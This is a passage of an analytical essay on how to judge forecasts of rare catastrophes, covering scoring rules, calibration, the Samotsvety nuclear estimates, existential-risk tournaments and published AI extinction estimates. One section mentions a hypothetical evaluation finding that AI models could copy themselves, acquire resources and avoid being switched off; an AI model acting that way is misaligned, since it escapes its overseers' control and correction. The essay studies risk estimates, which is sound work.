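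A good overall Brier score is also weak evidence of skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of 100 questions, half with a base rate of 50 per cent and half with a base rate of 5 per cent. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.149, while one who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50 per cent on all the other questions scores 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on rare events could match that score by correctly sorting the other questions into a 72 per cent group and a 28 per cent group, which is a much smaller achievement.

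Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for rare disasters because it severely penalises a forecaster who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. But when no disaster happens, logarithmic scoring can't extract more evidence than the Bayes factor provides, because the difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of that factor. Logarithmic scoring is also sensitive to mistakes in resolving questions. If a platform wrongly records one "no" in 200 as a "yes", a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.01 per cent will score better on average by reporting 0.5 per cent.

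Another common test is calibration, or whether events given a 5 per cent chance happen about 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster can pass it knowing only the base rate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a person who gives each of 100 possible popes a 1 per cent chance and is perfectly calibrated, since one of the 100 is elected. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5 per cent to each of the others. Her calibration looks worse because one in five of her 10 per cent candidates won, but her forecast was far more useful.

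Studies of small probabilities have had too few events to settle much. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) sorted its better users' forecasts on 48 questions into ranges, the lowest being 1 to 5 per cent, and found good calibration at the low end. But even if all 48 questions had been in that range, a true rate of 3 per cent would have produced only one or two events. Chance also affects scores on ordinary questions a lot. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* simulated outcomes for 64 questions, assuming the site's forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The forecasts still had a Brier score worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations, while giving 50 per cent to every question would score 0.25.

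Some evidence suggests that good forecasters can make fine distinctions near zero. In an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman describe a study that found geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when numbers were replaced with phrases or a few broad categories. Friedman said the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Rounding 1 per cent up to a category centred on 10 lowers accuracy almost every time, so the result suggests that forecasters were right to go well below 10, but it doesn't show that they could tell 1 per cent from 0.1.

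A more direct test would be whether accurate forecasters agree about catastrophes. They didn't in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk.

Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, objects to the whole approach in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), arguing that yes-or-no scores ignore the size of the loss, so good calibration means little when a few rare losses outweigh all the others. He is right that a Brier score treats a missed border clash and a missed world war as equal errors. Tetlock and colleagues reply that governments can't guard against every imaginable disaster, and that choosing between them means judging how likely they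 are, even if nobody states a probability. Their reply is a good reason to want accurate probabilities of rare events, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce them.

### Consistency, near misses and disclosures

Readers can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent even if no war occurs. When asked directly, one of Samotsvety's members put the risk to London in October at 0.12 per cent. The same person's other answers imply about 0.005 per cent for a war that spreads from Ukraine and 0.009 per cent for one that starts elsewhere, or 0.014 per cent in total. Whatever the true risk was, at least one of the two estimates must be wrong by a factor of about three or more. Consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy, though, because a forecaster could give every step a tenth of its proper probability and still produce answers that agree.

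Near misses are more common than strikes, so they provide more evidence. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of a Russian strike at 5 and 16 per cent. They agree that Russia would visibly move warheads out of storage before any strike, and that a third of such moves would lead to a strike. They must then put the chance of a move at 15 and 48 per cent. If no warheads move, the Bayes factor is 0.85/0.52, or 1.6, in favour of the lower forecast, and about six crises without a move would favour it by 20 to 1. In 2022 the forecasters mostly didn't publish probabilities for such steps, and American officials admitted that they might not notice if Russia moved a few small weapons. This method also can't test the one-in-three estimate, which matters most once warheads have moved.

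Later disclosures can change our assessment of the forecasts much more than the outcome does. A document showing that Putin had approved launching a strike if Kherson's garrison was surrounded would be strong evidence against the lowest forecasts. Disclosures so far have come mainly from American officials, and the Kremlin's records are closed. Even a full record might not settle which forecasts were most accurate, because it would show what Putin decided but not what he would have done if the battle had gone differently. Historians have studied the Cuban missile crisis for more than 60 years and still can't say whether Kennedy's or Bundy's estimate of the odds was more accurate.

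### Drift and the dispute within Samotsvety

The way forecasts change can also reveal errors. If a forecaster expects to give a higher number next week, she should give a higher number now. Her forecasts for the same event should therefore form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the present one.

A fall can still be more likely than a rise. Suppose a forecast gives a 16 per cent chance of a strike within a year, with the same risk every month. If there is no strike, it should fall to 14.8 per cent after one month and 8.3 per cent after six. In the rare case of a strike it jumps to 100 per cent, which keeps the average across both outcomes at 16 per cent. Lewis points out that forecasts on questions with a deadline usually behave like this, so a steady decline isn't a sign of irrationality. A good forecast would have declined as Metaculus's did, from 7 per cent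 in October to 1 per cent at the end of the year.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the idea into a test. They measure movement by adding the squares of the changes in a forecast. For a rational forecaster who starts at p and eventually learns the answer, the average movement must be p(1 − p). Across more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20 per cent too much movement, which suggests that people changed their minds too readily. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* ran a version of the test on the second half of the life of 5,335 questions and couldn't reject rational updating.

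The test has almost no statistical power for a single rare event. For a forecast that starts at 16 per cent, the expected movement is 0.134, but nearly all of that comes from the few cases in which a strike occurs. In a year without a strike, with monthly updates, the movement is only about 0.002. A perfect forecaster and a complacent one would produce much the same record, and Augenblick and Rabin note that one series of very small changes is not enough to reject rationality.

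Samotsvety's members argued about this in October 2022, when the team raised its estimate of the risk to London from March's 0.012 per cent for one month to about 0.02 per cent for the next one to three. In a footnote to the Samotsvety post, Nuño Sempere wrote that the size of the revision, or at least of his own, showed that the earlier probability "wasn't a martingale". He thought it had not allowed for how much the situation might change, and that the team should perhaps give probabilities closer to 50 per cent. Other members replied that the March forecast had covered only one month, although the team had also expressed it as a yearly rate. They added that the world might have ended up in one of the worst 10 to 20 per cent of scenarios.

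The other members had the better case. A consistent forecast has at most a 1 in k chance of ever rising to k times its starting value, because a higher chance would push its average later value above its starting value. So a rise from 0.012 per cent to the unrounded October figure of 0.019 per cent can happen up to 63 per cent of the time without any mistake by the forecasters. The gap looked larger before the team corrected its averaging error, but even a fivefold rise could happen up to one time in five.

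The two forecasts also covered different months, so they weren't forecasts of the same event. The closest thing to a March forecast for October is a remark in the original Samotsvety post that the crisis would quite likely become less acute, which doesn't conflict with what happened either. If the team had seen an 80 per cent chance that the monthly risk would fall to a third of its March level and a 20 per cent chance that it would quadruple, the expected risk would have stayed about the same. The team's change of members doesn't affect Sempere's complaint about his own numbers, but one person's single revision is very little evidence.

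Research on how people revise their beliefs gives some reason to doubt the October numbers instead. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that forecasters who revise in small steps are more accurate. Most of what outsiders learned that autumn came from speeches, which were weak evidence because Putin had made threats before. The annexation and the retreats were stronger evidence, so the team may have been right to revise its estimate but may have revised it too far.

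### Events that would leave nobody to keep score

Almost all the forecasters would have survived a single Russian tactical nuclear strike in Ukraine, so the Bayes factor of 1.13 needs no correction for survival. A war that killed nearly everyone would require one, because only survivors can look back on a crisis. Tetlock and colleagues remark that no one will ever know how "lucky" the world has been to avoid World War III.

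Suppose two forecasters give 5 and 16 per cent to a war that would leave one person in ten alive. Among all the people who might be alive afterwards, the share who would find that there had been no war is

(1 − p) / (1 − p + 0.1p)

which is 99.5 per cent if p is 5 per cent and 98.1 per cent if p is 16. The Bayes factor falls from 1.13 to 1.01. If the war would kill everyone, every survivor would see a peaceful history under both forecasts, and the factor would be exactly 1. On this argument, decades without extinction say nothing about how likely it was.

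Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction, because they disagree about whether an observer's own survival counts as evidence. The correction takes survival as given, but survival is itself more likely if the risk was low. In the example, the chance of surviving is 95.5 per cent under the lower forecast and 85.6 per cent under the higher one, a ratio of 1.12. Multiplying this by the corrected ratio of 1.01 gives the original 1.13.

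The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example suggests that survival can be evidence even when the survivor couldn't have observed anything else. If 50 marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, she should suspect that they meant to miss. The example fits people who lived through October 2022, because they existed beforehand and could have estimated their chances of surviving. It fits less well when someone born in 1990 reasons about 1962. A war then might have prevented her birth, and it is unclear whether she should treat being born as a lucky escape.

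Whether survival counts as ordinary evidence matters most for high estimates. With a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the chance of surviving the 69 years from 1953 to 2022 is 93 per cent. With a 1 per cent risk it is 50 per cent, and with a 5 per cent risk it is 3 per cent. If survival counts as such evidence, the record favours 0.1 per cent over 5 per cent by about 32 to 1, but over 1 per cent by less than 2 to 1. If it doesn't, the record can't rule out even a 5 per cent risk.

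If a forecaster gave extinction a probability of zero and was wrong, no one would be left to show it. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict each other's judgements and are scored as soon as everyone has answered. This gives them a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody will be able to settle. But it rewards agreement, so forecasters who all made the same mistake would get excellent scores.

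## Specialists and generalist forecasters compared

In March 2022 the nuclear specialist J. Peter Scoblic estimated the danger to a Londoner to be about 15 times as high as Samotsvety's generalists did. Scoblic and Rosenberg published his reply as an example of the dialogue between specialists and forecasters Rosenberg was trying to encourage. One exchange can't show whether specialists usually give higher numbers, or which group to believe when they do. Researchers have since asked much larger groups of specialists and generalists the same questions, and the specialists usually do give higher numbers. How much weight those numbers deserve depends on why they are higher.

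### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison ran from June to October 2022, during Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Philip Tetlock, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and extinction risks generally.

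Everyone first made forecasts alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers then had superforecasters and experts debate in separate online groups. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone forecast again after another round of debate. The organisers offered prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, based on how well people predicted one another's answers.

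In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median answers at the end of the tournament. The third column shows the answers of specialists in each risk, except in the last two rows, which use experts from all fields.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
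|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Specialists and generalist forecasters differed by ten percentage points on AI catastrophe and by four on nuclear catastrophe, and they disagreed about which was the bigger danger. On extinction, however, the ratio between the two groups' estimates was nearly the same for AI and nuclear weapons, so the contrast depends on which outcome is compared.

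Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough probability that a catastrophe would end in extinction, although medians don't divide exactly. For nuclear catastrophe, this probability is about 2 per cent for the superforecasters and about 7 per cent for the nuclear specialists. For AI, the corresponding figures are 18 and 25 per cent. Superforecasters and specialists therefore disagreed about nuclear weapons mainly over whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction, and about AI mainly over whether a catastrophe would happen.

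The teams' written arguments fit this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, much of the dispute over nuclear weapons concerned nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. One team was suspicious of the research because much of it comes from people who have campaigned for arms control, but admitted that frightening results may have led researchers to campaign. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, found that the teams argued mostly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Sceptics said that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of hunting down millions of people in remote places, and others replied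 that it might have to succeed only once.

Thirteen nuclear specialists and about 30 AI specialists supplied the figures in the third column, so recruiting a few different people could have changed them noticeably. Despite their differences, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks.

The tournament's organisers asked for the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was 1.5 per cent, and that of the four nuclear specialists who answered was 2 per cent. Spread over the period from 31 October 2022, when forecasting closed, 1.5 per cent is less than 0.06 per cent a month. That autumn, the Swift Centre's panel, which also included superforecasters, put the chance of a hostile detonation in Europe at about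 0.7 per cent a month. These two groups of generalists differed about twelvefold, more than generalists and specialists differ in any row of the table. Part of the gap may arise because a battlefield strike might have killed fewer than 1,000 people, and because some tournament participants may have answered in the summer and never returned to the question.

### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They would find this puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence as ideal Bayesians do. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong.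 The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also expected other people's long-run estimates to be higher than they were.

The format may be partly to blame. Several participants described it in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that often took so long, more than a week, that the participant had forgotten the question. Another doubted that comment threads were suitable for such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51 per cent among the experts and 19 per cent among the superforecasters.

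Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour lower estimates, since in both groups the people who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower risks. The five AI specialists in the top fifth of their group gave a median of 3 per cent for AI catastrophe and 0.24 per cent for extinction, close to what superforecasters said, but five people is a very small sample. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together.

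### AI sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more time. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

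The researchers had four possible explanations for the gap. The two sides might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments, or they might have different expectations for the next few years, different expectations only for the longer run, or different views of the world that go well beyond AI. Karger thinks the study counts against the first two. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and largely understood each other by the end, yet the groups barely converged. This makes the tournament's clumsy comment threads a less convincing explanation, although these 22 people were selected because they disagreed so strongly, and others might be easier to persuade.

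If the second explanation had been right, events would soon have settled the argument. The researchers looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. The best one could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap.

The worriers' estimate depended most on whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics agreed that this finding would be alarming. It would have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, still a twenty-fifth of the worriers' starting point. But they thought the finding only about 1 per cent likely, so it accounted for just 0.01 percentage points of their original estimate, and they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

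The groups were much closer on some other questions. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the worriers 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people in at least 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worriers 40 per cent, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next 1,000 years, which included AI killing half of humanity and making life much worse for the rest.

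Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. If the sceptics' 30 per cent were spread evenly over the millennium, a little over 2 per cent would fall before 2100. They gave 0.1 per cent for that period. Unless the broader definition explains most of the difference, they expected the danger to come mainly after 2100, even though they thought very capable AI would probably arrive before then. It is hard to know how seriously to take this, because forecasters have no record over anything close to 1,000 years, and 30 per cent may mean little more than that a great deal can happen in that time.

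### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both specialists and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by a wider margin. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

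| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Bayes factor for the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

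The four results aren't independent, because someone who underestimated AI in 2022 would have got all four wrong for the same reason. Multiplying their factors, which gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists, therefore overstates the evidence. The true figure is probably closer to the 3.7 from the Olympiad question alone. The tournament's nuclear question provides far less evidence. No nuclear weapon killed 1,000 people by the end of 2024, which favours the superforecasters' 1.5 per cent over the specialists' 2 per cent by a factor of only 1.005.

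The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only on AI. Their success there may partly reflect a habit of expecting their own subject to move quickly.

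Specialists and generalist forecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both specialists and generalists did much better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors predicting no change.

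The researchers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. But forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their long-term estimates, so it can't yet help anyone choose between the high and low ones.

In 2025 the institute also said it was preparing a continuing panel of experts to forecast AI progress. Asking the same people repeatedly should show whether they revise their views when AI progress differs from what they expected, which a single tournament can't show.

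### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

The tournament had only 13 nuclear specialists. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 specialists, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for the chance that by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5 per cent among specialists, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent among the public. The specialist and superforecaster medians convert to monthly rates of about 0.02 and 0.004 per cent.

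Estimates varied more within the groups than between them. A quarter of the specialists gave 18.5 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 1 per cent or less, which is at or below the typical superforecaster's estimate. Being a nuclear specialist is therefore a rather weak predictor of the number someone will give.

The superforecasters' figure is also hard to reconcile with the tournament, where they gave a 1.83 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance of 10 million deaths by 2045, which should be more likely, since a war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million. Different people answered two years apart, and the tournament's deadline was five or six years later, but it would be surprising if those differences explained the whole discrepancy. The specialists'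 answers, 3.4 per cent for the larger catastrophe and 5 per cent for the smaller, are at least in the right order.

Williams and colleagues also asked about events that might happen by 2030. A conflict here means one that kills more than 500 people in a year.

| Event by 2030 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% |
| Conflict between Russia and a NATO country other than the United States | 10% | 5.5% |
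| Conflict between Russia and the United States | 5% | 1.8% |
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear launch in the mistaken belief that an attack is under way | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 1% | 0.05% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% |
| Another new state acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 5% |

The specialists and superforecasters nearly agreed about Taiwan, but their estimates for an accidental detonation differed 20-fold. The specialists put the probability of a deliberate attack, a mistaken launch and an accident at almost the same figure, about 1 per cent, although these could happen in very different ways. Some of them may have been using 1 per cent to mean "very unlikely". The superforecasters gave different estimates for the three, though nothing shows that they were right to distinguish between them as they did. They were more pessimistic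 than the specialists about the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, so they weren't more optimistic about every risk.

The two groups had similar opinions about nuclear strategy. The researchers asked everyone to choose between statements about, for example, whether deterrence is fragile and whether a nuclear strike would bring retaliation, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices. Much of the fivefold gap may therefore come from how people turn an opinion such as "deterrence is fragile" into a probability.

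The superforecasters stayed at 1 per cent despite knowing what specialists thought. They predicted the specialists' median for 2045 better than the specialists did. The specialists who were worst at predicting it had a median of 25 per cent for a catastrophe, while the best third had 2 per cent, which suggests that people with very high estimates don't realise how unusual they are. On the events up to 2030, however, specialists were better at predicting specialists' answers, and those who did this well tended to give higher risks of catastrophe. Using such scores to choose between high and low estimates would therefore give opposite results for the two sets of questions.

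### The Carnegie workshops

Some of the disagreement could come from asking about decades of world history at once. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment instead asked 36 specialists and forecasters about particular crises, in three workshops, one each on North Korea, Russia and China. For each country, they read four one-page scenarios, all set in 2029 and beginning with 25 deaths.

The researchers defined six thresholds: the opening crisis, 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and an adversary's nuclear strike on a US state. Each participant estimated the chance of going from one threshold to the next, and could add the chance of skipping some. The participants discussed how a crisis might escalate but kept their numbers private to avoid copying one another.

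The participants disagreed by many orders of magnitude about the chance of nuclear use, and even more about the chance of a strike on a US state. Part of this disagreement comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Giving each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance produces an overall chance of one in 100,000, while giving each 1 per cent produces one in ten billion. The most extreme answers came from a scenario about China. If that crisis began every second, one participant's estimates implied a strike on a US state after about 11 seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

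In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to predict how a crisis would unfold, but they were more confident when they gave probabilities. There were 16 possible routes from the opening crisis to a strike on a US state. On average, participants gave the route they thought most likely a 70 to 75 per cent chance of being the one taken, if such a strike happened. Yet in every scenario, participants were split between five to eight different favourites. At most one of those could be the most likely, so many participants were confident in the wrong route.

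The Carnegie Endowment found no relation between participants' expertise and how likely they thought escalation was, whereas specialists in the surveys were more pessimistic. But each workshop had only 12 to 14 people, and their estimates spanned many orders of magnitude, so a fivefold difference between two groups could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some specialists also seemed to find the task itself difficult. Not everyone knew what a conditional probability was when the day began, and some still struggled after an explanation and practice. The nuclear experts generally expected a conflict to develop quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers. The forecasters expected events to move more slowly and said such a limit would have lowered their estimates. A survey that asks only for a final probability would not reveal this disagreement about how quickly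 wars escalate.

### Why specialists give higher numbers

Specialists may know more about how things could go wrong. The AI results give this some support, since the AI specialists anticipated rapid progress better than the superforecasters did, but the nuclear results give it very little. In the tournament, the nuclear specialists and the 45 experts from other fields both put the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8 per cent. In the 2045 study, estimates did not rise or fall with years of experience, and the public, who presumably knew least, gave the highest estimate. Williams and colleagues also cite Tetlock's small 1997 survey, in which 11 nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 at 29 per cent and 23 laypeople put it at 30 per cent. The superforecasters are the outliers on nuclear risk, so it may make more sense to ask why their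 estimates are so low.

Self-selection probably accounts for part of the gap over AI. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to make a career of studying the danger than someone who doesn't. If only believers enter a field, an outsider learns nothing new from the fact that people in it believe in the danger. In the tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that experts who volunteer to spend months arguing about the end of the world must be unusually open to strange ideas, whereas superforecasters normally enter long tournaments as a hobby.

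The participants' answers on different risks support the same conclusion. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and few of them can have been experts on all three. A general sense that the world is fragile would explain this better than expertise would. In the 2045 study, Williams and colleagues used a different safeguard by requiring several years of relevant work and asking people to nominate colleagues who disagreed with them. The fivefold gap still appeared. But the team had emailed 514 specialists directly, and only 110 people finished the first survey, so those who answered may have been more worried than those who didn't.

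If specialists exaggerated the importance of what they studied, those who worked on one region should have considered it the most likely source of a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues checked this for four regions. Specialists who chose to answer questions about Korea gave it a larger share of the risk than others did, with a median of 28 per cent against 20, but the differences for the other three regions were not significant.

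The Brookings commentary attributed some of the high numbers in 2022 to advocacy, but this explanation is less convincing. In the 2045 study, staff of advocacy organisations tended to give higher estimates and people with government affiliations lower ones, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much. Government staff may also have reasons to sound calm. In the tournament, usernames were mostly anonymous and the money rewarded accuracy, so people had little to gain by exaggerating. Someone who has spent a career warning about a danger may sincerely overrate it, but that comes from self-selection or habit, and rewarding accuracy won't remove it.

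How people handle small probabilities probably matters too. In a public survey the institute ran alongside the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when it asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could account for a difference between 0.38 and 3 per cent.

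The superforecasters' low numbers come partly from their reliance on base rates. They usually begin by assuming that the world will go on much as before. Over two or three years this works well, as the success of the no-change rule on the 38 questions shows, but it worked badly for AI, where they gave what happened an average probability of less than 10 per cent. It is also least helpful for events that depend on technology that doesn't yet exist. Eight decades without a nuclear war between great powers are at least some evidence about nuclear deterrence, whereas decades without an AI catastrophe are hardly evidence about machines more capable than people, because no such machines existed. The superforecasters' low estimate therefore deserves more trust on nuclear weapons than on AI.

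The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the AI specialists' from 2 to 6 per cent. This later question covered extinction from any cause. The specialists' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. On these answers, a superforecaster who now admits having badly underestimated the technology could still think extinction much less likely than a specialist does.

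The next large batch of tournament questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent. If he has, the result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Either result would be evidence about how fast AI develops, but the two groups could come to agree on that and still disagree widely about whether AI will kill anyone.

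## What the AI catastrophe estimates measure

Estimates of AI catastrophe have the same defects as the nuclear estimates of 2022. People quote them without the event, the deadline or the condition, and details change in the retelling. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), supported Coxon and put the chance at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. A week later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his claim as a 10 per cent chance by 2030, perhaps by confusing it with Coxon's. The earlier deadline more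 than doubles the implied monthly risk, from 0.09 to about 0.2 per cent.

### Who has given which number

The standard survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their group has since run a newer round, and AI Impacts wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results would be out soon, but a year later researchers were still using the 2023 answers as the benchmark. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 per cent of their explanations, so they were probably repeating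 human estimates to some extent and are not a second panel of experts.

The most recent expert forecasts with clear definitions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, asked experts about 24 risks.

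Individual researchers have given some of the highest estimates. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports Hubinger's, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports the estimate of Turner, a former DeepMind researcher. The table's entries for older and better-known names come from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and quotations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

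| Who | Date | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | The same | None | None | Median 10% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
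| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| MIT study's experts | June 2026 | Catastrophe such as over a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Metaculus users | 2023 or earlier | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | None | 4% |
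| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda | September 2026 | Extinction | None reported | None reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | By September 2026 | Extinction | None | None | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Extinction | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | 10 years | None | One in three |
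| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 2023 | It "turns out catastrophic" | None | None | 20% |
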